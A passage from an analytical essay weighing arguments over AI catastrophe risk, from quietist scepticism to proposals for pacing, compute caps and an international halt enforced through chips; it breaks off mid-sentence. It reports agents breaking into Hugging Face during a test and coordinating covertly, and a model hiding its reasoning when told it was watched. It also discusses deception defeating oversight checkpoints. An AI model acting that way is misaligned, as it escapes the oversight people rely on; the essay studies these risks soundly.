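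Narayanan adds that AI is much better at tasks with checkable results. He thinks self-improvement could soon make models faster and cheaper but will do less for creativity, which nobody knows how to test. His group has tried to measure this by giving AI agents research problems from finished papers that were not yet public and asking the papers' researchers to judge the results. In *At a glance*, a list of their essays, Narayanan and Kapoor summarise the August 2026 result as showing that agents can't yet do open-ended AI research. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), who ran the study, found that the agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. Two cases are too few to establish much, and the study tested only one generation of models.

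Benchmark results are the strongest evidence against a stall in AI progress. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which humans can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra scored 62.7 percent in September 2026, while the best model in March had scored 0.5 percent. Astra scored 99.9 percent with software that used OpenAI's own methods for managing the model's memory. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of mathematics problems hard enough to occupy specialists. The Chinese outlet QbitAI (2026), in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, gives the best score as about 5 percent in July 2025 and 97.6 percent in September 2026. Epoch AI corrected the problem set between those dates, so the two scores are not strictly comparable, but the corrections cannot explain most of the gain.

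Sceptical forecasts have done badly too. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, recalls a 2022 tournament in which superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, gave a 2.3 percent chance that AI would reach a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI reached that score in July 2025. Williams also cites an assessment by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities. It found that since October 2025 Anthropic's models have improved on benchmarks at nearly twice their earlier rate, probably in large part because of AI itself. This is compatible with Anthropic's finding of no sustained doubling that it could attribute to AI, but it comes close to the feedback that Thorstad doubts.

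Quietists can answer that puzzles and proofs have checkable answers, so progress on them is what Narayanan predicted. Some of the newest results make this reply harder to defend. In July 2026 Narayanan said that language models seemed nowhere close to making the surprising connections between fields that people associate with great discoveries. In November, a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Williams calls perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Others have since verified the proof. Their verification does not establish how much of the insight came from the model, but few sceptics would have forecast the result.

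AI's capabilities could still level off, since every trend eventually ends. But a quietist who relies on this would have to predict a stall that has not begun and also show that systems at today's level are harmless. Narayanan and Kapoor avoid this difficulty because they accept that capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely.

### Whether ability gives power

Narayanan and Kapoor define power as the ability to change one's environment. Modern humans have nearly the same bodies and brains as their distant ancestors but are far more powerful because they have better knowledge and tools. AI is another tool, so the fair comparison is between an AI system acting alone and people using AI. In chess, a human partner now adds almost nothing to an AI, but Narayanan and Kapoor think few important tasks are like chess.

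Skeptics of these fears argue that a system needs power to cause a catastrophe, and that power in most fields depends on things outside the computer, such as permission, money, laboratory equipment and other people's trust. On this view, institutions control these things and grant them slowly, so they can keep even a very capable system from becoming very powerful.

Narayanan gives the example of medicine, where the hard part of producing a new treatment is often a clinical trial that involves thousands of patients and may take 10 to 15 years. Other tasks have limits that no amount of intelligence can remove. Nobody can forecast the weather precisely a year ahead, because tiny measurement errors grow until they make the forecast useless.

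Narayanan and Kapoor draw two testable predictions from this. They expect that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams of them, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The second prediction covers only persuasion against self-interest, so an AI that raised more money for charity than professional fundraisers would not refute it, since people often give willingly. They admit it is unclear how much allowance to make for minor human weaknesses such as impatience, which leaves room for disputes about whether a prediction has failed.

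Figures on adoption mostly support the argument. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, reports that the share of firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months, based on a regular US Census Bureau survey. If adoption followed the usual S-shaped curve, it would reach 90 percent of firms in about nine years. The survey counts a firm as a user even if it uses AI for very little, so deep changes would take longer.

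The consulting firm McKinsey surveyed larger companies for *The state of AI in 2026* (2026). Among those with more than $1 billion in revenue, 40 percent were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. Yet the share of companies reporting any effect on profit stayed at 37 percent. McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI, so it had little reason to understate the benefits, though companies' own estimates of how AI affected their profit are imprecise.

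Narayanan's group attributes the weak results to the unreliability of AI agents. It measured the reliability of agents from three leading companies over about 24 months, including whether an agent succeeds consistently on the same task, copes with small changes in its environment, detects its own failures and avoids irreversible ones. Accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability rose only five or ten percentage points. An agent that always succeeds on the same 70 percent of tasks is useful because a firm can give it those tasks, while one that fails at random 30 percent of the time on any task is much less useful.

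According to Narayanan, writing and debugging code was only about a third of software engineers' work, and the rest was deciding what to build and taking responsibility for the result. If nothing else changed, even an AI that coded instantly would make engineers only 1.5 times as productive, because the other two-thirds of the work would take as long as before.

These facts bear on whether AI's abilities turn into economic power, but they do not show that those abilities are growing slowly, and they are little guide to misuse. The journalist Derek Thompson praised Narayanan and Kapoor's essay but thought it too relaxed about cyberattacks and biological weapons. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in May 2026 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, conceding that attackers do not have to wait for slow organisational adoption. Their reassurance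 about misuse depends instead on the offence-defence balance.

Advocates of curtailment also object that people can simply give power to AI systems, and that competition may push them to do so. A company that lets AI make its decisions might outperform one that waits for human approval. Technologik's *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* calls this appeal to competitive pressure "handwavy", since deployment still has to get through courts, regulators, old computer systems and political opposition. A speaker in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma* similarly expects significant friction before armed forces, governments and companies can use a model, however good it is.

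Narayanan and Kapoor also think that businesses have reasons to keep control of AI, because badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be worth using. They cite self-driving cars, where the cautious Waymo leads the industry, while the more aggressive Cruise lost its licence and closed. But this protection depends on AI being unreliable, and every AI company is trying to make it more reliable. Firms would have much less reason to supervise a system that almost never made visible mistakes.

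Finally, Narayanan argues that society should refuse to let AI systems own companies and hire and fire people, which he thinks would be a disaster for human dignity and democracy even if the systems were perfectly aligned. He says this refusal will take hard work and new policy. So the claim that AI's abilities won't give it power is partly a forecast and partly a commitment to withhold that power, and the commitment needs laws to back it. A quietist who relies on such laws cannot also say that AI needs no special restraint, although limits on what AI may control differ from limits on how capable it may become.

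### Whether people will have time to correct errors

Solutionists expect researchers to notice failures in weak models before stronger models arrive, while quietists expect organisations to notice them in unimportant jobs before giving AI important ones. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a robot told to get paperclips from the shop as quickly as possible. If it ignores traffic laws or steals, its owners will shut it down and redesign it. A system that takes instructions too literally would therefore fail long before anyone put it in charge of a factory.

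This argument also holds only if failures appear while the stakes are low, people notice them, and somebody corrects them before the harm spreads. A deceptive system violates the first condition because it behaves well in unimportant jobs and badly once it has power. Narayanan and Kapoor call deception an engineering problem. Developers can examine a model's internal workings, use other AI systems to look for signs of deception, and place several defences between the model and anything dangerous.

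In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) note that critics of the fear of extinction often make their case in interviews and opinion pieces, and that philosophers have rarely tested it. They reconstruct three such arguments premise by premise. One is the checkpoints for intervention argument, which relies on the many points between today's AI and a catastrophe at which people could step in.

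The number of checkpoints matters less than whether they fail together. If there were ten, each with an even chance of stopping the danger, and they failed independently, all ten would fail about once in a thousand times. But suppose there is also a one-in-ten chance of something that disables every checkpoint, such as a system that can deceive all its overseers. The chance that all ten fail then rises to about 10 percent, and adding more checkpoints hardly lowers it. Quietists tend to assume that checkpoints are independent, while people who fear superintelligence imagine an opponent that looks for a way around all of them.

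The incidents of July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, count against the premise that people will notice. The Cognitive Revolution's *AI in the AM* (2026), a podcast summary, reports that the researchers running the evaluation were not the first to spot the problem in any of the known cases. OpenAI discovered one compromise because the agents had overloaded an internal system by using it as a message board. It discovered another compromise eleven days after it began and three days after Hugging Face had disclosed it. The same source notes that the logs existed, so the company could build real-time alerts. This supports the weaker claim that people can learn to notice quickly after a failure has shown them what to look for.

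Kaplan, a technology entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, draws a calmer conclusion from such incidents. In *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, an interview with Mounk, he calls extinction by AI "a made-up risk" that comes mainly from science fiction. He compares it to an alien invasion, which he cannot rule out but does not worry about. His argument does not depend on AI progress stalling, since he thinks AI may already have reached something like AGI. The comparison has an obvious weakness, because companies are trying to build advanced AI and nobody is trying to cause an alien invasion. It also leaves open how he would tell a made-up risk from one that has not happened yet.

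LeCun gives another reason to think people could contain a failure. If somebody builds a dangerous system, many well-funded groups with good intentions will have their own systems, some designed to stop it. On this view, the spread of AI protects people because no single system can outmatch all the others.

LeCun's argument that good AI systems would stop a rogue one works if the good systems are about as capable as the rogue, have permission to act, and can respond before it does irreversible harm. A pathogen would fail the last condition, because detecting its release would not make anyone immune. The defending systems must also be on the right side, but many of them might be copies of one model with the same hidden flaw, and Mounk pointed out to Kaplan that the agents in the Hugging Face incident coordinated with one another. The argument is strongest if many developers build varied systems,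 and weakest if one system pulls far ahead.

### Whether talk of extinction serves other ends

Some critics accuse AI companies of exaggerating the danger to make their products look powerful and to get rules that shut out competitors. Others, often critics of AI's present harms, say that talk of extinction distracts people from bias, misinformation and the loss of privacy.

Swoboda and colleagues set out the second version formally. Its first premise is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for self-regulation, leads companies to frame public debate around future risks, and leads politicians to concentrate on future AI. The second premise is that if it has these effects, it distracts from the real harms of today's AI. Together, the premises imply that talk of existential risk does distract from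 those harms, so the argument depends on whether they are true.

Critics of the claim that alarm about AI distracts from current problems doubt that the alarm increased investment. Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold between 2022 and 2023, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT explains both the money and the alarm. Even if alarm attracted money, some of it could pay for work on current problems. They also note that many signatories of the 2023 statement on extinction were from outside the industry, including academics, politicians and people from civil society. These objections show that the causal claim lacks evidence, but distraction may still happen, since ministers and newspapers have limited attention.

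Another argument they reconstruct, from human frailty, shifts the focus from machines to the people who build and use them. Someone who thinks human malice and carelessness are the real danger has good reason to worry less about AI with goals of its own. But if careless or malicious people are the problem, giving more of them a powerful tool makes it worse, so this version of quietism fits badly with a relaxed view of proliferation.

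The first version, that people exaggerate the dangers for profit, is more convincing against some people than others. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google partly so that he could criticise AI freely. OpenAI lost an expected product when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, and the reasons it gave were unlikely to attract customers. But Anthropic and OpenAI would gain if governments restricted open-weight models, which compete with their paid services, so their evidence for such a rule deserves careful independent checking.

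People who dismiss the danger have interests as well. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said in June 2025 that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said about AI, and accused him of believing AI was so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. Amodei denied holding that view. Anthropic would benefit from having fewer competitors, while Nvidia would lose sales if governments limited the training of large models. Fortune put Nvidia's data-centre revenue at $89 billion for one quarter of 2026.

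Donald Trump rejected new limits on AI in September 2026. Axios reported his claim that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, and the Associated Press reported his vow never to "stifle" the technology. Both are statements about policy, and neither gives a reason to think the danger is small. He also has a political interest in the investment boom and in staying ahead of China. Because both sides have interests at stake, there is good reason to look for evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's honesty, such as tests that outsiders can repeat, but those interests can't settle how dangerous AI is.

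### Non-proliferation and resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor's view of proliferation is the part of quietism that most directly opposes curtailment. They define non-proliferation as policies that limit how many actors can obtain powerful AI, including licences to build models, bans on open weights and export controls. They think such policies are impractical and brittle, and create new dangers.

Curtailment is impractical because the knowledge is already widespread and well-funded organisations can afford the training. Nuclear controls work as well as they do because a bomb needs enriched uranium, and they have still required an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. AI has no ingredient that is as easy to control. As training gets cheaper, governments would have to watch more people, and eventually restrict published research, access to paid models and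 perhaps the movement of researchers.

"Brittle" means that the policy works until it fails, and then fails badly, because it depends on a single barrier. If somebody steals the weights, or a technical breakthrough makes training cheap, the capability spreads through a society that has prepared no other defenses. Narayanan and Kapoor compare the policy to a dam, which does more damage when it breaks if more water has built up behind it.

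The new dangers come from concentration. If thousands of applications depend on the same few models, a single flaw exposes them all, much as worms in the 2000s spread through computers that all ran Microsoft Windows. Concentration also gives a few companies great economic and political power, and outside researchers lose the access they need to study the models' safety. Narayanan and Kapoor also oppose making developers responsible for preventing misuse of their models, because the request often doesn't show what the user intends. A request for a persuasive email looks the same whether it comes from a marketing department or a fraudster.

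A resilience approach places defences outside the AI model. Filters, safer browsers and operating systems, and staff training protect against fraudulent email. Defences against hackers more generally include paying people who report flaws, testing software automatically, and using AI to look for weaknesses in schools, hospitals and power grids. Defences against biological weapons include screening orders for synthetic DNA, tracking dangerous materials, and asking trusted experts to look for gaps by trying to get round the controls. These measures work whether or not the attacker used AI, and they also protect against people who have a model and would never accept a safety fix to it.

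Narayanan and Kapoor find the spread of AI tolerable and in some ways useful. Defenders need capable models too, and can use them to find flaws in their own systems before attackers do. They cite the history of fuzzers, programs that find flaws by feeding software huge numbers of unusual inputs. Fuzzers have long been far better than unaided humans at finding some kinds of flaw, and anyone can download them, yet they came to be used mainly for defense. Open models also create competition and let more people study the risks.

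Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the change may be painful, as it was in the early years of the internet, when attacks caused billions of dollars in damage and 15-year-olds could bring down leading websites. They say that many systems are now at real risk, that restricting access to advanced models might help in the short run, and that tests before release could give defenders more time. They regard export controls on chips as a modest measure. They object to relying on delay when open-weight models are only months behind.

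The formula for the chance of catastrophe shows how much that last point matters. The earlier case had 4 holders under a limit and 200 without one, each with a yearly chance of 0.1 percent. Suppose resilience takes five years to build and then cuts every holder's chance a hundredfold.

| Policy (all figures illustrative) | Chance of catastrophe in ten years |
|---|---|
| Limit lasts five years, no resilience | 64.0% |
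| No limit, resilience after five years | 63.6% |
| Limit lasts six months, resilience after five years | 59.8% |
| Limit lasts five years, resilience after five years | 3.0% |

Neither policy does much alone. Adding a six-month delay to resilience helps little, but adding a five-year delay makes an enormous difference because it protects the world while defences are being built. Quietists and advocates of curtailment might therefore agree that resilience is needed but disagree on the factual question of whether any limit can hold for years. If none can, resilience is still the better investment, but it must come much sooner than in this example.

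Governments' record on resilience gives reason to doubt that they will do it well. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that this record is underwhelming, and that US federal agencies struggle with work that requires many bodies to act together. It is unfair to compare non-proliferation as governments would actually practise it with an ideal version of resilience.

### Responsible scepticism and its limits

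Williams, a philosopher at the University of Sussex, sympathises with the quietists but thinks many of them claim too much. He defines the superintelligence perspective as the expectation that AI will soon automate AI research, that this will quickly produce systems far more capable than any human, and that those systems will transform the world very soon afterwards. He counts Narayanan among the responsible sceptics, who doubt this without denying how fast AI's abilities are growing or assuming that human thought has some quality no machine could copy.

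One reason for doubt is that extraordinary things rarely happen, so a forecast of the largest and fastest transformation in history needs extraordinary evidence. But Williams argues that neither this nor any other sceptical argument he knows decisively refutes the superintelligence perspective. At most, he thinks, these arguments show that it is wrong about speed and scale. Its supporters could still be right about the direction, which he considers hugely important. In *Dan Williams on Why AI (Probably) Won’t Kill Us*, an interview with Mounk, he says he expects a change at least as large as the Industrial Revolution in a much shorter time.

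He concludes that sceptics must accept that the believers may be right, and that this possibility should weigh heavily in collective decisions. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that full self-improvement might increase the risk of people losing control of AI, and a sceptic who sees even a small chance of this has some reason to prepare. Narayanan and Kapoor resist basing calculations on such a chance, because there are no similar past events from which to estimate it. They prefer policies that help, or at least do no harm, whichever view turns out to be correct.

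Most of their programme would help in almost any future, including early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, stronger democratic institutions and better-prepared defenders. They treat open model releases separately, because these would help if AI is a normal technology but might make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend pursuing such releases cautiously while staying ready to change course.

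It is hard to see how anyone could reverse the publication of a model's weights, since nobody can recall them, whereas restrictions are sometimes easier to reverse. Narayanan and Kapoor's own example is the US government's attempt to control encryption software, which the courts and the executive eventually abandoned. They would answer that such powers can also become permanent, as surveillance did after terrorists began using dynamite, and that every month of restriction deprives defenders of tools. Whether a mistaken release or a mistaken restriction is worse depends on how dangerous the next model is, so a quietist who accepts Williams's argument needs tests of each model before its release instead of a general confidence that technologies turn out to be normal.

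## The case for curtailing development

Advocates of curtailment and some quietists want developers to test each model before releasing it. But developers can only test a model they have already built. Advocates of curtailment think building the most capable systems is dangerous in itself, because a system could escape its developers' control before release, or thieves could copy its weights. They want limits that apply earlier, when a company trains the system or buys the chips.

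### Proposals from pacing to a halt

Pacing is the mildest proposal. Companies would keep developing frontier models, but slowly enough for safety measures to catch up. The phrase appeared in a July 2026 letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, and then in the title of Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The news agency ANI reported that he wanted outside evaluators placed in the companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to hosting evaluators without waiting for others.

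Amodei has since published a second part, and the AI blogger Zvi quotes it at length in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Amodei's essay sets out a minimum for American law, including risk assessments, testing and auditing, and evaluators with the same access as employees. States could go further, and companies would stay liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Amodei still rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian countries might develop powerful AI first.

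Controlling the pace of AI development requires a way to measure it. According to Zvi in *AI #197*, OpenAI has suggested using the perplexity of its base models. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, and a base model is one that has not yet been trained further for particular tasks. A limit based on base-model perplexity would miss the abilities that developers add in that further training.

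The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. The statement is a single sentence and does not specify who would enforce the prohibition. People with very different ideas about policy could sign it, but a government could not turn it into law without deciding which systems count as superintelligence.

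In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre, who helped to found the institute, proposes hard caps of 10²⁷ operations for training a model and 10²⁰ operations per second for running one. The training cap is about thirty times Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used to train Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Aguirre wants to prevent systems that combine generality, autonomy and high capability, and to build AI that works more like a tool.

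More than two dozen researchers proposed a stricter limit in October 2026. They want manufacturers to stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make chips that can only run existing ones, for perhaps ten years. Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* calls this a "hardwired" pause.

The strongest proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Barnett and Scher wrote their paper on avoiding extinction. MIRI's *Summary* distinguishes an "off switch" from a halt. The off switch is the laws, institutions and monitoring that would let governments shut down unsafe projects and check that no others exist. MIRI thinks the off switch could take years to build, so governments should start before they agree on whether to use it. A disaster might persuade them to declare a short pause while they arranged a long moratorium. They might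 also act sooner, since the first disaster could be too large to recover from. Narrow AI for biology and medicine could continue throughout.

| Proposal | What it forbids | Who enforces it | What would lift it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pacing | Development that outruns safety measures | National regulators, and companies by agreement | Safety measures catching up |
| *Statement on Superintelligence* | Developing superintelligence | Unstated | Scientific consensus and public support |
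| Compute cap | Training or running models above a set amount of computation | Governments, through law and chips | Left open, since tool-like AI would replace what it forbids |
| Hardwired pause | Making chips that can train frontier models | Governments, through chipmakers | About ten years passing |
| Off switch and halt | All dangerous AI development, everywhere | Parties to an international agreement | Enough understanding to solve the safety problems |

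### The argument

The case for any of these limits has four premises:

1. Advanced AI is highly dangerous.
2. Safety work will not be ready in time.
3. Governments can enforce a limit.
4. People will use the time gained well.

Solutionists reject the second premise, most quietists reject the first, and Narayanan and Kapoor reject the third as well.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, makes the case for restraint in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026). He says that safe development depends on three things: progress in safety, the ability to judge how risky the next step is, and "capability restraint", the ability to slow or steer development when safety requires it. He argues that restraint matters because safety work takes time, even if AI systems do most of it. Some opponents of restraint admit that in certain realistic scenarios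 humanity survives only by slowing down. Carlsmith says that in those scenarios their position amounts to "our plan is to die".

That is a strong argument for being able to slow down, which is why he cares so much about "building the brakes". It is a weaker argument for slowing down now, because opponents can reply that they do not know whether they are in such a scenario.

Some experts think they probably are. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training language models on human feedback, thinks there is a one-in-three chance of AI powerful enough to overthrow a government within a year if nobody slows down. He puts the chance of a disastrous outcome at 50 percent if developers go as fast as they can (Zvi, 2026, *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*). Many forecasters shortened their timelines in November after METR reported on how much AI is accelerating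 AI research. In *AI #194*, Zvi says he thinks they overreacted, and advises readers to prepare both for upheaval in 2027 and for a mostly normal life in 2029. These are personal judgements, and the first premise can be true even if Christiano's dates are wrong.

Christiano also supports the second premise. He doubts that companies' risk assessment methods are mature enough to show when things are starting to go wrong. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, gives the example of GPT-6 Astra, which recognised about half the time that it was in a test and wrote down much less of its reasoning when researchers told it somebody was reading.

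However, this argument depends on how hard alignment is. Curtailment helps most if researchers are making progress but need a few more years. The extra time is unnecessary if alignment is easy, and more alignment research will not help if the problem is hopeless. Someone who thinks it is hopeless would have to favor a permanent ban or another use for the time.

### Whether rivals would hold back

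People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. Carlsmith thinks it may be more like a stag hunt, in which hunters do best by cooperating if the others cooperate and by going alone if they don't. In his hypothetical example, the chance of extinction is 50 percent if your country builds superintelligence and its rival doesn't, 60 percent if only the rival does, and 10 percent if neither rushes.

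Suppose, for illustration, that a world order led by your country is worth 1, one led by the rival 0.5, extinction 0, and a world in which neither rushed 0.75 if people survive. Suppose also that if both rush, the chance of extinction is 55 percent and each side is equally likely to win.

| Expected value to you | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 0.68 | 0.20 |
| You rush | 0.50 | 0.34 |

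Each side does best by matching its rival, whether the rival rushes or holds back. With these values, holding back is better if a side thinks there is at least a 44 percent chance that the rival will hold back too. So officials who keep saying the other side will never cooperate can make that come true.

The result depends on how bad a world led by the rival would be. If it were worth less than about a ninth of a world led by you, rushing would be the better choice even if the rival held back. The result also depends on both sides believing in the danger, since a government that dismisses the risk of extinction will consider only the benefits of winning. Carlsmith accepts both points, and he thinks some advocates of curtailment are too quick to dismiss the threat of permanent authoritarian rule.

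When American writers mention a rival, most mean China. According to Nautilus, neither the American nor the Chinese government has been willing to slow AI through regulation. Axios reported that after Donald Trump met Xi Jinping in September 2026, Washington announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Beijing's statement called the latter the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune. The incident channel does not commit either side to a limit, but it could help each side learn something about what the other would do.

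Carlsmith describes a range of ways to bring a rival in, from free agreement to force. In 2024, Amodei proposed an approach near the middle, in which democracies would use their lead in chips to gain military superiority and then offer other countries a share of AI's benefits in return for support. Scher and other colleagues have proposed a treaty that the United States and China would both join willingly.

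### Enforcement through chips

All the stronger proposals depend on the same fact. Training a frontier model takes an enormous number of specialised chips, and very few companies can make them. Enforcement would work roughly like this:

1. Governments control the source. The Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC uses them to make most of the best AI chips. Both depend on extremely expensive equipment that few others could replace.
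2. They follow the chips to their buyers, with the licences and location checks that Hendrycks and colleagues describe. Large data centres need so much power and construction that they are hard to hide.
3. They limit what the chips can do. Carlsmith lists ideas from Aguirre, including chips that connect only to approved chips, meters on how much a model runs, speed limits, and attested training, in which a developer can prove how it trained a model.
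4. Inspectors check the declared sites, as they do under arms-control treaties.
5. If a country expels the inspectors, the others can threaten to attack its data centres, either by hacking or physically. Carlsmith suggests that an agreement could even require countries to build approved data centres in places vulnerable to attack, so that nobody gains much by cheating.

The last step gives the others some force, but it also creates a risk of war between great powers.

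The hardwired pause would reduce the need for inspection. The statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, two of the researchers behind the idea, described it to Nautilus. Manufacturers could omit or restrict the chip operations that are needed to train a model but not to run one. They could also make chips that run only approved models. People could keep using existing AI, which removes one of the main economic objections to a pause. But governments would still have to watch the training chips already in data centres, because the change would affect only new chips.

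Controlling chips works only while production stays concentrated. MIRI warns that the approach will become much less promising if the supply chain expands before governments act. Export controls could therefore make a later treaty hard to enforce, because they encourage China to build a second supply chain.

### How cheaper training weakens a limit

A fixed cap on training computation allows more capable models every year, because training keeps getting more efficient. If efficiency triples each year, as is commonly estimated, a government would have to cut a cap of 10²⁷ operations by two-thirds annually to keep the same systems out of reach. After three years the cap would be about 3.7 × 10²⁵, close to the estimated training computation of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each cut would bring more companies and universities under the rules, most of them with no interest in superintelligence.

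Efficiency also helps evaders. Carlsmith uses the estimate by Ho and colleagues, in round numbers a halving every eight months, to calculate how long a secret project would need to match a leader who has stopped. Extending his calculation to their whole range, from 5 to 14 months, gives:

| Evader's share of the leader's computation | Halving every 5 months | Every 8 months | Every 14 months |
|---|---|---|---|
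| 10% | 1.4 years | 2.2 years | 3.9 years |
| 1% | 2.8 years | 4.4 years | 7.8 years |
| 0.1% | 4.2 years | 6.6 years | 11.6 years |

Every tenfold reduction in the chips that evaders can get adds a little over two years at the middle rate. Stricter chip controls therefore add time, but with diminishing returns, because cutting evaders from a tenth to a hundredth of the leader's computation means finding most of the remaining hidden chips.

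The table may be too pessimistic, because research on algorithms also uses many chips for experiments and would slow down in a pause, or too optimistic, if AI speeds up that research. Carlsmith concludes that a large coalition could be reasonably confident of preventing a catastrophic system for at least a few years, and possibly a fair amount longer, but he doubts that it could do so for decades.

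Advocates of a longer halt therefore want to limit research as well as chips. MIRI would restrict the publication of methods that greatly reduce the computation needed for superintelligence, and steer important researchers towards safer work. Christiano also calls for a pause on algorithmic progress until security and alignment are ready. Research is harder to monitor than chip production because it doesn't need a factory. Carlsmith thinks the surveillance a government would need to be highly confident that no secret research was under way would be much more frightening than the monitoring of chips. He compares the problem with the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no effective way of checking compliance and which the Soviet Union violated for years with a huge weapons programme.

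### What happens to those who don't stop

Many opponents of a pause say it would let laggards catch up. If American companies stopped and Chinese ones continued, the pause would gain roughly as much time as the American lead, about seven months on average. After that, the world would face the same risks with less careful developers in front. This is a good objection to a national pause that lasts longer than the lead. An agreement that includes the laggards largely avoids this problem, though some developers could still evade the agreement.

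The lead may also shrink more slowly than critics assume, since followers would have nothing new to copy from the leaders. Amodei argues that the United States has other ways to hold China back and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Zvi thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests.

A company that has to stop in one country could also move its staff to another, and a government that signs a treaty could keep a secret project. In the illustrative model, three covert holders could undo much of a cap's benefit. Advocates of curtailment reply that a secret project has to use fewer chips, recruit fewer people and avoid customers, so it moves more slowly than the open race it replaces. This reply is convincing for companies but much less so for states.

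A ban on training also doesn't prevent the theft of a model that already exists. Christiano worries that if developers built a very powerful system and then delayed its release for safety, somebody would steal the system or the methods behind it. On this view, companies have to improve their security before they reach the point where they want to stop.

The objection that troubles Carlsmith most is that enforcement would concentrate power. This need not happen within a country, where a regulator can enforce rules without building the technology itself, as the US Federal Aviation Administration does with aircraft. But no neutral regulator exists to enforce limits between countries. A strong limit could therefore push governments towards a single joint project, or towards one country powerful enough to stop all the others. Whoever ran that project or country could control the most powerful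 technology in history.

MIRI replies that the danger is greatest if one country wins a race and then imposes a halt, and relatively low if many countries build the off switch together. Carlsmith adds that designers could spread authority across independent bodies, make powers expire unless renewed, and require openness. Neither reply removes the tension, because an organisation strong enough to stop China or the United States would be hard for anyone to restrain.

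In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, the technologist and science-fiction writer Naam (2026) thinks concentration of power is the greatest risk. He wants many competing AIs, and he wants developers to use each other's systems to check their own. But he says he would reconsider if he believed that one AI model "by itself could pose a material extinction risk". His disagreement with MIRI is therefore largely about the first premise, and evidence about the danger could change his view of enforcement.

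### What the time is for

Carlsmith thinks the best use of a pause is alignment research, done mostly by AI systems because human researchers are too few and too slow. A halt that shut down all powerful computing would prevent AI systems from doing this research. He would therefore rather require developers to show that each step is safe before they take it than have a single long pause after which the race starts again.

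Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI doubt that anyone now alive is clever enough to solve alignment, and propose using a halt to make people more intelligent first. Carlsmith expects this to take more than a decade, since researchers have to develop the technique, and the enhanced people have to grow up or recover and then do the alignment work. Copying a human brain in a computer would produce researchers who could work much faster, but one 2025 estimate found that fewer than 500 people were working directly on this. Carlsmith doesn't think a halt can last long enough for either plan.

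Allowing safe projects to go ahead, which Carlsmith calls "green-lighting", may be harder than stopping them. Within one country, a company can show its safety case to a regulator that does not compete with it. An international inspectorate would include people from rival countries, and a good safety case might reveal how the system works. If the United States and China each expect the other to learn their secrets, neither will submit its best work. Leaked methods would also help secret projects, which would reduce how long the pause could safely last.

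Companies have already run into a mild form of this problem. Zvi reports that labs that promised embedded evaluators the same access as employees have not fully provided it, partly to protect their intellectual property. If companies hesitate to trust evaluators they invited, governments will be slower to trust inspectors from a military rival.

Some people fear that a pause would never end. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* distinguishes technology moratoriums that governments or scientists soon lifted from those that became indefinite bans. Scientists quickly lifted the 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA, for example. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that AI progress depends on a wave of investment, so a pause would probably start a slump from which the field might recover only slowly. The post considers never developing superintelligence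 worse than even a moderate risk of extinction.

Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, finds it hard to understand the fear that restricting AI now would mean losing its benefits forever. She compares it to a person on fire refusing water in case he can never get warm again. She argues that if AI is as valuable as its supporters think, later generations will not forget about it. She also considers the harm from too much regulation tiny compared with the harm from too little. But regulation that concentrates power could do lasting harm, so her argument supports rules that slow development better than it supports the institutions that would enforce a halt.

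### The cost of delay to people now alive

About 60 million people die each year. If safe superintelligence could cure most diseases and greatly extend life, each year of delay would mean that some people now alive die before they can benefit. Nick Bostrom analysed the effect of delay in a 2026 paper that considers only existing people. According to Carlsmith, the paper generally supports a slowdown of at most a few years, once developers have the most advanced systems they can make safe. This can hold even if the initial risk is 99 percent, because delay helps existing people only if the risk falls fast enough to outweigh the deaths in the meantime.

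A simplified version shows how the trade-off works. Let *r* be the current risk that superintelligence kills everybody, and *m* the yearly chance of dying from something else. Waiting another year improves the chance of living to see safe superintelligence if it reduces *r* by more than about

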